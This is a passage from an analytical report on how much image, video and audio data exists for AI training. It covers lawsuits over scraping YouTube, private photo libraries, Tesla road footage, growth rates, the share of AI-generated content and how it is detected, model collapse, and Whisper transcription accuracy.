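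The Amazon case raises a problem of proof. The creators sued Amazon, OpenAI and Apple on the same day in April 2026, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026). They accuse Amazon of taking millions of videos to train its video generator, Nova Reel. Amazon replied that the creators had not linked it to particular datasets and called their claims "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. After the creators revised their complaint, Amazon argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the claim fails because the videos are publicly available.

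Published lists of links can help creators connect their videos to the companies that trained on them. Like LAION's image datasets, many video datasets contain links instead of files, so each company that uses one has to download the videos itself. A creator who finds their video on such a list, and can show that a company trained on the list, has evidence that the company downloaded it. A company that keeps its sources secret is harder to sue, which gives developers a reason to disclose less about their training data.

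Record companies and musicians have used the same law against the song generators Udio and Suno. In April and May 2026 a New York judge, Alvin Hellerstein, allowed claims against Udio to proceed, first from record companies and then from independent musicians. The musicians say that Udio bypassed controls on YouTube and Spotify, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). In August a Massachusetts judge let similar claims proceed against Suno and wrote that the dispute over access and copying "cannot be resolved on the pleadings".

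Musicians have also sued Google over Lyria, its music generator. Google differs from the other defendants because it already stores the recordings on YouTube. For those files, the main questions are whether the uploader had the right to license the music and whether the licence covers training.

### How settled the law is

The creators told the court in the Apple case that eight courts had already rejected Apple's arguments. Their brief lists eight decisions, but they came from six judges, because Hellerstein and the Massachusetts judge each made two. The brief cites one of the eight, *Yout v. Recording Industry Association of America*, only as comparable. Later rulings against ByteDance, Apple and Runway add to the count. This is a strong trend among trial judges, but one trial judge's decision doesn't bind another.

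The *Yout* case could produce a more authoritative ruling. Yout, which sells software for saving audio and video from YouTube, asked a Connecticut court to declare the software legal. The court refused in 2022, partly because YouTube has no download button and its terms restrict users to streaming. Yout appealed, arguing that a missing button isn't a technological measure and that the court had confused access with copying. The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, according to Chambers. A decision on the appeal would bind federal courts in New York, including those hearing the Runway and Udio cases, but not those in California or Seattle.

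Two rulings on scraping Google's search results show how much can depend on the particular complaint. SerpApi sells data it scrapes from them. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that Google sued SerpApi under section 1201, and that a California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again. Less than two weeks later, a New York judge let the discussion site Reddit proceed with a claim against SerpApi and the search company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb report that this judge treated Google's system for detecting bots as an access control. The judge also found it plausible that Perplexity had broken the law directly, because it decided how to get round that system and ran the searches itself. An AI developer may therefore be liable for using a scraping tool even if another company built it.

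Congress lets the Librarian of Congress exempt certain lawful uses from the ban every three years. No current exemption covers downloading millions of YouTube videos for commercial use, according to Ted Entertainment, and Apple has not asked for one.

### How much video each company can count on

At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 text tokens per second of video, the difference between Google and its rivals is large.

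| Video | Hours | Tokens (trillion) | Compared with text on the indexed web |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of YouTube | 2.5 billion | 198 | 39% |
| One per cent of YouTube | 25 million | 2 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia's raw video for Cosmos | 20 million | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Videos transcribed by OpenAI | 1 million | 0.08 | 0.02% |

The first row shows the most that Google could use from YouTube, and the last two show what rivals are known to have collected. A developer with as much video as Nvidia and as many images as Google's largest disclosed set would have about 4 trillion tokens in total, less than 1 per cent of the text on the indexed web. Rivals may hold much more than they have disclosed, but an estimate that counts all 198 trillion tokens for every developer relies on access that only Google is known to have.

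Companies can also pay for video. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI developers were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. At those prices, as much video as Nvidia collected would cost

20 million × 60 × $1 to $4 = $1.2 to $4.8 billion.

The largest AI companies can afford that, but licensing all of YouTube would cost $150 to $600 billion. A license for a ten-minute video would cost $10 to $40, far below the minimum of $200 in damages for each act of circumvention. If the creators win, licensing will look much cheaper than scraping, at least to companies that expect their scraping to be discovered.

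Most other large archives are also controlled by a single company, as YouTube is by Google. TikTok may hold 0.7 to 1.2 billion hours, or 55 to 95 trillion tokens at the same rate per hour. The creators claim that ByteDance scraped YouTube despite owning TikTok. If true, this suggests that short clips are a poor substitute for YouTube's longer and more varied videos. Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and Bilibili has a large collection of Chinese video, but there is no reliable public count of hours for either company.

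Broadcasters' archives are easier to license, because the owners are used to selling footage. They are also smaller. If 1,000 channels had each kept everything they broadcast over 20 years, they would have

1,000 × 8,760 × 20 ≈ 175 million hours,

or 7 per cent of YouTube. Repeats would reduce that considerably, and a broadcaster often lacks the rights to films, sport and music that it has shown. But even a tenth of those hours would nearly match the 20 million that Nvidia gathered for Cosmos.

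## Private photo libraries, social media images and vehicle footage

Companies hold photographs and recordings that web crawlers cannot reach, in cloud backups, behind social media logins and in cars' onboard storage. Some of these collections are larger than anything on the open web. But each belongs to a single company, and privacy law and the company's own promises limit how it can use the data.

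### Photo libraries

In May 2025 Google announced that Google Photos, its backup service, stored over 9 trillion photos and videos for more than 1.5 billion monthly users. That is about 6,000 items per user, and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 4.36 trillion images online. Google didn't say how many of the items were videos, and that number could matter more than the total. If one item in ten were a 20-second video, the videos would total 18 trillion seconds, twice the length of everything on YouTube.

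Apple manager Della Huff says in PetaPixel's *How Apple is Changing the Ways You Find and Enjoy Your Photos* (2024) that people take over three trillion photos and videos a year on iPhones. Unless a large share of these are videos, Epoch AI's figures of one to two trillion photos a year on all cameras are too low.

Much of this material would be of little use for training. Huff mentions receipts, screenshots, memes and photos taken to remember where the car is parked. MacStories' *Apple's September 2025 Event* (2025) reports that people took 500 billion selfies on iPhones in a year, about a sixth of Huff's total.

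Both companies limit training on private pictures. Apple says it does not train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features, on users' private data. The Photos app also analyses pictures on the phone, so Apple's servers don't need to process them for those features.

Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that Google does not train generative models "outside of Google Photos" on personal data in a user's library, which leaves room for training models used within the service. If the user connects the library to another Google service, Google may also train on summaries, inferences and generated media based on the pictures, though not directly on the pictures. A model could therefore learn from a written description of a private photograph.

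Google has different rules for pictures that people send to its other services. 9to5Google reported in June 2026 that Google keeps media from features such as Lens, its visual search tool, for up to four years and intends to train AI models on it.

### Public posts on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has admitted training generative models on photos and text from public social media posts going back to 2007, according to Hyperallergic's *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns*.

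*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that Meta trained on public Instagram posts. Meta started with about 17 billion images, more than CommonPool's 12.8 billion but far fewer than the 100 billion in Google's largest disclosed set.

DINOv3 learns from images without captions, so its developers couldn't filter the images by caption score. Instead, they used an earlier model to group similar images at five levels, from 200 million small groups to 25,000 broad ones. They then sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. This left 1.689 billion images, a tenth of the pool.

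In a shorter test run, a model trained on the selected images identified plant and animal species with 81.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent for one trained on the raw pool. A score for finding matching photographs of Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 to 85.2. The two ImageNet scores barely changed, and one fell slightly.

The same method would work on private snapshots, which rarely have captions. Keeping a tenth of Google Photos would leave about 900 billion items, nine times as many as Google's largest disclosed image set. More pictures might not have helped DINOv3, though. Its main training run used 4,096 images in each of its first million steps, or 4.1 billion in total, so Meta would have used only a quarter of its pool even if it hadn't selected images.

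### The dispute over training in Europe

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, in March 2024 that it planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns. In December the EU's data protection authorities issued general criteria for judging such training, and Meta revised its proposal. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) gives 27 May 2025 as the planned start of training.

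Meta limits its AI training on Europeans' data to adults' public content and their exchanges with Meta's AI, according to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). It excludes private messages with friends and family, and public posts from users under 18. Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025) notes that the public content includes old photographs as well as new ones. To keep their posts out of the training, users can fill in an objection form or make the posts private.

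The main legal dispute is whether an opt-out is enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent. Meta relies on another basis, "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

The privacy group noyb argued in May 2025 that Meta should ask users for consent, and that it would have enough data to learn European languages even if only 10 per cent agreed. Meta has roughly 400 million users in Europe, so 10 per cent would be 40 million people. The argument is weaker for images of rare subjects, because the people who agree may not include anyone who photographs a particular village or festival.

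noyb also complained that Meta would honour only objections made before training began, whereas Meta promised that users could object at any time. Both could be true in practice, because a late objection affects only later training runs.

So far, regulators and courts have mostly sided with Meta:

- On 23 May 2025 a Cologne court refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. Freshfields (2025) reports that the court found Meta's approach lawful under the standards for urgent proceedings, which are less thorough than a full trial.
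- On 19 June an Amsterdam court barred Meta from using one objecting user's data until it decided the main case. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*, the court acted mainly because the use of the data could not be reversed, and did not rule on the wider legal questions.
- On 16 March 2026 the Irish regulator decided one of noyb's complaints about Meta's plans, filed in June 2024. noyb lists the case as lost.

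### Photos still on the phone

Meta has also asked for access to pictures that people have not posted. In June 2025 it was testing a Facebook feature that uploads photos from a user's phone and suggests edits and collages. Meta said then that it did not "currently" train on these pictures. The feature, which users have to turn on, reached the US and Canada in October 2025, and Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026) announced it for the EU and UK in April 2026.

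Even with the feature on, Meta may use a picture from the user's library to improve its AI only if the user edits it with Meta's AI tools or publishes it, according to a Meta spokesperson in PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* (2025). The April announcement has a similar exception for pictures that people publish or share with Meta's AI features.

The feature therefore lets Meta find good pictures among the receipts and screenshots and encourage people to post them. If 100 million users each shared 50 extra pictures a year, Meta would gain 5 billion images, almost a third of the pool it collected for DINOv3.

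### Road footage

Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that large-scale adoption of self-driving cars would produce an unprecedented amount of road video. The amount that a fleet's cameras could record is

cars × hours driven × cameras per car.

Tesla had sold more than 8 million cars by late 2025, and its current models have eight cameras. Inside Autonomous Vehicles quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that a passenger car is in use for 10 or 12 hours a week. At 11 hours, with every camera running,

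8 million × 11 × 52 × 8 ≈ 37 billion camera-hours a year.

Tesla's own figure is lower. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that the fleet can provide 500 years of driving data a day, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate Full Self-Driving*. That is 4.4 million hours a day. If each hour of driving yields eight hours of video, the yearly total is 12.8 billion camera-hours, which is still five times the length of everything on YouTube. If cars are used as much as Musk says, 2.6 to 3.1 million of them would drive that much, so Elluswamy may have left out older cars or those that don't share data.

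Sending all this video to Tesla would be expensive. At 1 gigabyte per camera-hour, the average car would upload about 380 gigabytes a month, and most of it would show an empty lane or the back of another car.

Tesla instead looks for particular events. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's AI director, explained the process in 2019, according to a viewer's notes in kiddz's forum thread *Tesla Live Stream*. Engineers decide what the driving model needs to learn and set triggers, which are rules for what the cars save. Tesla retrains the model on the clips it receives, then tests the new version in "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions without controlling the car. Its mistakes show the engineers what to collect next. Drivers' steering and braking also provide labels without extra work, because they show what a person did in each situation. Tesla still used triggers in 2025 for cases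 such as complex intersections and unpredictable behaviour, according to Merritt (2025).

A large fleet helps most with rare events. Suppose a mattress falls off a truck in front of a car once in a million miles. Carscoops reported in 2026 that Tesla's cars cover about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software, switched on. They would encounter about 29 such cases a day, while a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would encounter one every 50 days. But if each case supplied ten seconds of video from each of eight cameras, the 29 cases would add up to only about 39 minutes.

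It is unclear how much footage Tesla has used for training. In July 2026 Elluswamy said Tesla had trained on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. If a lifetime means 80 years of nonstop driving, that is 700 million hours, which the fleet drives in 160 days. If it means the time one person spends at the wheel, at 11 hours a week for 60 years, the total is 34 million hours, or eight days of the fleet's driving. Even the lower figure is more than the 20 million hours of raw video that Nvidia collected for Cosmos.

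Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has far less footage under either interpretation. It said in 2022 that it had 16 million one-minute clips, or about 270,000 hours, from 25 years of driving.

More driving doesn't guarantee a better driving model. Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Carscoops reported later that year that Tesla's customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with Tesla's driving software on, but that an unsupervised version still seemed far off. The comparison is imperfect because most of those miles probably never became training data.

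### Glasses, home cameras and paid recording

The same calculation works for other cameras that record everyday life. One million home security cameras running around the clock would record 8.8 billion hours a year, more than three times the total length of all videos on YouTube. Nearly all of this footage would show an unchanging room or driveway, so filtering for motion would remove most of it before training.

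Smart glasses record less but move with the wearer. A million people each recording ten minutes a day would produce about 61 million hours of video a year. Meta collects images from its Ray-Ban glasses when wearers ask its AI about what they see, according to Arab Times' *Meta rolls out AI photo editing suggestions for Facebook users*. These are mostly single pictures rather than continuous video.

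Robotics developers can also pay people to wear cameras while they cook, clean or assemble things. This footage shows hands at work from roughly the position of a robot's own camera, which is rare in other video. A thousand people recording six hours a day for 250 days would produce 1.5 million hours, compared with about 3,700 hours in Ego4D, a well-known research collection of first-person video. Wages at $20 an hour would total $30 million. Creators have received $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage, so buying the same amount from them would cost at least three times as much.

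### Why so little of it is available

A company that unlawfully trains a model on personal photographs can be forced to delete the model as well as the pictures. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, to delete models it had developed with customers' photos and videos. The company had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them. The privacy group noyb argues that a European court could require the same of Meta. It also argues that Meta would have to delete the whole model if it had mixed European data with other data, although copies that other people had downloaded would remain.

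Encryption protects some pictures more reliably than a company's promise not to train on them. Meta cannot access the photographs and voice messages people send on WhatsApp because they are encrypted. But Google can analyse the pictures in Google Photos, so it could train on them if it changed its policy and the law allowed it.

The table converts these collections at Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per image or second of video. It counts every item in a photo library as a single image, so the first two rows are probably too low.

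| Collection | Size | Tokens (trillion) | Company with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | 9 trillion items | 198 | Google |
| iPhone photos and videos, one year | 3 trillion items | 66 | None to the full set |
| Instagram images collected for DINOv3 | 17 billion images | 0.4 | Meta |
| Tesla driving, one year, eight cameras | 12.8 billion hours | 1,010 | Tesla, for selected clips |
| Footage Tesla has trained on, one camera | 34 to 700 million hours | 3 to 56 | Tesla |

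The vehicle footage in the fourth row amounts to twice as many tokens as all the text on the indexed web, but most of it shows road surface. Elluswamy uses a different counting method and puts 30 seconds of driving at billions of tokens before compression. At 22 tokens a second for each camera, the same 30 seconds from eight cameras would be 5,280 tokens.

Rivals can't easily combine these collections. Google's *Photos API User Data and Developer Policy* forbids outside developers from using the Google Photos API to train competing products, and Apple says its crawler does not collect data from sites that require a login. But exclusive access is not always decisive. noyb pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had built better models than Meta's without access to social media data.

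Some owners of photo archives want to sell them. Reuters reported in 2024 that Photobucket, an older photo-hosting site with 13 billion photos and videos, had discussed prices of 5 cents to $1 per photo with AI developers. At those prices, the archive would be worth $650 million to $13 billion if every item were a photo. The 9 trillion items in Google Photos would cost $450 billion at 5 cents each, and the pictures belong to the people who took them.

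## Adding each year's new material and subtracting what AI made

Every stock counted so far keeps growing, so a forecast for 2030 also has to estimate how much is added each year. AI models generate a growing share of those additions. A generated picture adds little beyond what its model learned from other pictures, so an estimate of new human-made material has to subtract it.

### How much people add in a year

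In the latest industry forecast, Rise Above Research expects people to take more than 2.5 trillion photographs a year by 2029, according to The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken*. An earlier edition, summarised by the photo-software company Mylio, gives 1.5 trillion for 2022 and 1.98 trillion for 2026. The two editions together imply growth of 7 to 8 per cent a year. The 2022 figure is 7.5 to 30 times the one in Epoch AI's paper from that year, which also came from Rise Above Research.

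Nobody counts these photographs directly. *How many photos?*, by the blogger dmalitz, traces the published figures to market research that seems to rely on surveys. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) reports a higher estimate from the website Photutorial, 2.1 trillion photographs in 2025 or 5.3 billion a day. But 2.1 trillion a year is 5.8 billion a day, and 5.3 billion a day matches Photutorial's total for 2024. Photutorial also builds on Rise Above Research's forecasts, according to 16Best's *How Many Photos Are There?*, so its estimate is not an independent check.

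People delete many of the photographs they take. Rise Above Research estimated that almost 9 trillion distinct photographs were stored in 2022 and over 12 trillion in 2025, an increase of 10 per cent a year. People took a little over 5 trillion photographs in those three years, so the number stored grew by about six for every ten taken.

YouTube reported an average of over 20 million video uploads a day in spring 2025, or over 7.3 billion a year. Luminate counted 106,000 new music tracks a day in 2025, up 7 per cent from 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. That is 39 million a year, but Luminate's total track count rose by 51 million, from 202 to 253 million, according to the trade site Radio Facts. The 12 million difference is unexplained.

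The Podcast Index grew by about 10 million episodes a year between Epoch AI's 2024 report and May 2026. That understates new production, because old episodes drop off the feeds. Listen Notes' yearly figures since 2014 average about 20 million episodes.

| Material | New items a year | Period | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken | About 2 trillion | 2026 forecast | |
| YouTube videos | 7.3 billion | Spring 2025 | 263 million at 500 hours a minute |
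| Songs | 39 million | 2025 | 2.6 million at four minutes each |
| Podcast episodes | 10 to 20 million | 2014 to 2026 | 7 to 13 million at 40 minutes each |

### More videos, but not many more hours

The number of new YouTube videos has grown much faster than their total length. The random samples imply about 1.5 billion public videos from 2020, and YouTube was receiving 7.3 billion uploads a year by 2025, a growth rate of 37 per cent a year, though the later figure may include private and deleted videos. According to the data company Statista, hours uploaded per minute grew by only about 40 per cent from 2014 to 2020, or 6 per cent a year. YouTube last gave a rate in February 2023, when it was 500 hours a minute, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer, so nobody outside the company knows the present rate.

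Shorts explain most of the difference. They make up over 90 per cent of new uploads by Omdia's count. Suppose that 18 million of the 20 million daily uploads are Shorts averaging 30 to 60 seconds, and that the other 2 million average 615 seconds, the mean for all videos in the 2022 sample. The daily total is then

150,000 to 300,000 hours of Shorts + 342,000 hours of other videos = 492,000 to 642,000 hours,

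or 340 to 450 hours a minute. Longer videos probably average more than 615 seconds, since the 2022 sample already included Shorts, so the true rate could easily be 500 or above. On these assumptions Shorts account for nine-tenths of the uploads but only 30 to 47 per cent of the hours.

Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of all 2025 YouTube videos "occurred in the first 10 months". Omdia probably meant that a quarter of all the videos on YouTube date from those ten months, since the literal reading would put three-quarters of the year's uploads in November and December. A quarter of all YouTube videos would be about 7 billion, compared with 6 billion if people uploaded 20 million a day over the same ten months.

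A forecast based on the number of videos would have YouTube growing by about 25 per cent a year (7.3 billion videos added to 29 billion). Measured in hours, the growth is 10.5 per cent (263 million hours added to 2.5 billion).

### Epoch AI's growth model

Epoch AI's estimates for images use a simple model:

uploads in a year = population × share of people online × output per user.

Villalobos and colleagues take the population from United Nations projections and hold output per user constant. For the share of people online they use an S-shaped curve that reaches one half in 2016:

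share online = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15 × (year − 2016))).

The stock is the sum of every year's uploads, and its growth rate is one year's uploads divided by the stock. Assuming a constant population, the growth rate is 8.6 per cent in 2022 and 6.0 per cent in 2030. The first figure is close to the 8 per cent in Epoch AI's 2022 paper. The rate falls because uploads level off once almost everyone is online, while the stock keeps growing.

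The curve rises a little too fast. It puts the number of people online in late 2025 at 6.7 billion, about 81 per cent of the world's population, while DataReportal's *Digital 2026* counts just over 6 billion.

Constant output per user is a weaker assumption. Villalobos and colleagues support it with the roughly steady number of tweets per Twitter user, and they tested the shape of their model on Reddit posts. Photography has changed much more. Rise Above Research estimates that people took over 8.6 trillion photographs in the 2010s, seven times as many as in the 2000s. Adding both decades to its figures for 2020 to 2022 gives about 14 trillion, nine times the total for 2022. The constant-output model gave 13 times, because it uses the same number of pictures per person for the early camera-phone years as for now.

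Output per user can also fall. Imaging Insider's *Rise Above Research Estimates that 1.13 Trillion Photos Will Still be Taken* (2020) reports a forecast that the number of photographs taken would drop by 18 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. In the forecasts, that number has since grown by 7 to 8 per cent a year. The number of internet users has grown by 2 to 4 per cent a year in Epoch AI's paper, so output per user would be rising by 3 to 6 per cent a year.

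Villalobos and colleagues also give an upper bound for video. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If every one recorded continuously for a year, the total would be

7 billion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

about 24,000 times the length of everything on YouTube. At 1 gigabyte an hour, storing it would take 61 billion terabytes, nearly twice all the data that the world created, captured or copied in 2018. One minute of recording a day per sensor would still produce 17 times YouTube's stock each year. Cameras are therefore not what limits the supply of video. The limits are what people choose to record, keep and share.

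### How much of the new material is AI-made

Music has the best figures, because the French streaming service Deezer has run an AI detector on incoming tracks since January 2025. The table combines the company's announcements, Deezer (2025) and Deezer (2026), with figures from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). The last column comes from

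other tracks = AI tracks × (1 ÷ AI share − 1).

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

Uploads of AI tracks to Deezer grew ninefold in a year and a half, while uploads of other tracks showed no clear growth, so AI accounted for almost all of the increase.

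Deezer's cumulative count doesn't fit these daily rates. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company detected 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day. Improved detectors may have found older tracks that earlier versions missed.

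AI's share of listening is far smaller. AI tracks receive 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, however, so listening elsewhere may differ. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists.

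If a developer downloads everything, the AI-made share of its music will match the AI-made share of uploads. If it selects popular material, the share will be closer to AI music's share of listening. The stock may also contain fewer AI tracks than were uploaded, because Deezer plans to delete those that nobody has played for six months.

The best-known figure for AI-generated video comes from the video-editing company Kapwing, which opened a new YouTube account in November 2025 and classified the first 500 Shorts it was recommended. It judged 104 of them, or 21 per cent, to be AI-generated. Because these were recommendations to one account with no viewing history, the figure doesn't measure the share of uploads or what a typical person watches.

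Adobe Stock asks contributors to label AI pictures, and in 2025 its search filter showed that these made up nearly half of the site's images. Stock-photo sites are a poor guide to the rest of the web, though, because contributors can submit thousands of generated pictures in the hope of selling a few.

16Best cites an Everypixel Journal estimate that AI has generated over 30 billion images since 2022. That is less than half a per cent of the roughly 7 trillion photographs people took from 2022 to 2025. Photutorial puts the number of pictures in Google's image search at 136 billion. If all the AI images had been published, they would equal 22 per cent of that number, so AI's share of the open web could be much higher than its share of all pictures.

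The 30 billion is probably too low. TweakTown's earlier *AI has produced more images in 1 year than cameras have* estimated 2.5 million images a day from the image generator Midjourney, assuming 20 to 40 jobs a second. That counts one image per job, but Midjourney normally makes four. OpenAI said ChatGPT users made over 700 million images in the first week of its new generator in March 2025, a rate of 36 billion a year from one product.

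Listen Notes' removals imply that at least 26 per cent of new podcasts in the year to August 2026 were AI-made. The AI-made share of episodes or hours could be quite different.

### How detection works and how it fails

Some generators add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching program can find. Watermarks identify only material from generators that use them, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave them out.

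A camera or an editing program can attach a provenance label, which is a signed record of where a picture came from and how someone changed it. *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026) describes a service that lets photographers share the result of checking this record as a web page. Labels can help a developer collect pictures known to be real, but a missing label is not evidence that a picture is fake, because taking a screenshot removes the label and most genuine photographs never had one.

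Classifiers detect traces that a generator leaves by accident. Deezer (2026) reports that its classifier misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arrived each day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and flag fewer than nine human ones, leaving a collection that is 99.8 per cent human-made. The error rates are Deezer's own figures for fully generated music. Its chief executive told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

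People do much worse. In a survey for Deezer, 97 per cent of listeners couldn't tell two AI songs from one real song. A third would have picked the real song by guessing, so the test must have required more than picking the real song.

Classifiers that detect AI-generated images can become less reliable with each new generator, because they often fail on images from generators they weren't trained on. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) trained a classifier on images from an older type of generator and tested it on newer ones. The classifier labelled most of the newer images as real, because it had learned to recognise the older generator's traces and classed images without them as real.

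The simplest filter is the date, because an image that a crawler saved before 2022 almost certainly didn't come from a modern generator. But a date cutoff also excludes all the new material.

### Training on generated images

Missed AI images would matter most if they made later models worse. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023) by training a series of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before. When they used only generated faces, the pictures became worse and less varied with each generation. When they kept only the better-looking pictures, as people do when they choose what to post, quality didn't fall, but variety fell faster. Adding the same set of real photographs each time slowed the decline, and adding enough new photographs each time prevented it.

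*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand et al., 2023) found that models can stay stable without new photographs if the first model is good enough and real pictures make up a large enough share of the data.

The web keeps most of its old pictures when new ones arrive. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after n generations is

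n × the first model's error, if new data replaces old

at most π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × the first model's error, if new data joins the old.

When data accumulates, each generation's output is a smaller part of the total, so the errors it adds shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first generation's if data is replaced and 1.55 times if it accumulates. Experiments with image generators showed the same pattern, although the exact limit applies only to the simple model. These results are compatible with the decline Alemohammad and colleagues saw with a fixed set of photographs, because an error that eventually levels off still rises at first.

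Generated images are therefore unlikely to ruin the existing stock, as long as developers keep the older photographs. But generated images can still make the stock appear to grow more than it does.

### A corrected growth rate

For YouTube, the amount to subtract depends on how many of the new hours are AI-made. If 21 per cent of Shorts are AI-made and Shorts account for 30 to 47 per cent of new hours, AI-made Shorts make up 6 to 10 per cent of new hours. If half of all Shorts were AI-made, as with Deezer's songs, the share would be 15 to 23 per cent. These estimates exclude AI in longer videos, for which there is no comparable figure.

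| Material | Growth a year, all material | Growth a year, human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Stored photographs | 10% | About 10% |
| YouTube, in hours | 10.5% | 8 to 10% |
| Songs | About 25% | 11 to 14% |
| Podcast episodes | 7% | 5 to 7% |

The row for songs compares Deezer's uploads with Luminate's total of 253 million tracks. It changes the overall rate very little, because songs are short. Photographs and video make up nearly all the tokens, and they suggest growth of 8 to 10 per cent a year. But the YouTube figure does not subtract deleted videos. If 3 per cent of YouTube's hours disappeared each year, which is a guess, the low end of that range would fall to 5 per cent.

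A reasonable estimate is therefore that the stock of human-made images, video and audio grows by 5 to 10 per cent a year. At those rates it would grow by 34 to 77 per cent between 2024 and 2030. Epoch AI's high estimate is that it doubles, which would require growth of 12 per cent a year. If training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, each year's new material would delay a shortage by about three to five weeks.

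## Turning speech into text to extend the text supply

Transcribing recordings produces text that could add directly to the text supply. Its tokens can be counted, which avoids having to decide how much text a second of sound is worth. But people speak slowly, so even a complete transcript of online video would contain much less text than the web.

### How Whisper works

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's Whisper works. The program cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud the sound is at different pitches. A neural network called the encoder converts this chart into lists of numbers. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the words it has already written. The decoder also marks the time of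 each phrase, and the program uses these times to set where the next piece starts.

The decoder uses context, so it can often work out a word that the sound leaves unclear, but it can also write plausible words that nobody said. Early versions tended to guess the speaker's name, almost always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names. A short extra round of training on transcripts without names fixed this.

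Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio already had transcripts online. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts, 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. Many online transcripts come from older speech recognition programs, so the team removed those that looked machine-made, for example because they had no commas, but the rest still contained errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, credits the size and variety of this data for Whisper's ability to cope with noise and unfamiliar accents.

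### Accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent if the program adds many words. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on Fleurs, a collection of sentences read aloud in about 100 languages. The table gives results for the best version of Whisper in the paper.

| Language | Word error rate |
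|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.0% |
| English | 4.2% |
| German | 4.5% |
| Hindi | 21.5% |
| Swahili | 39.3% |
| Hausa | 88.9% |
| Yoruba | 94.8% |
| Gujarati | 102.7% |

The amount of training data explains most of these differences. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. On that trend, a language with 1,000 hours and a 40 per cent error rate would need 16,000 hours to reach 20 per cent and 256,000 to reach 10 per cent.

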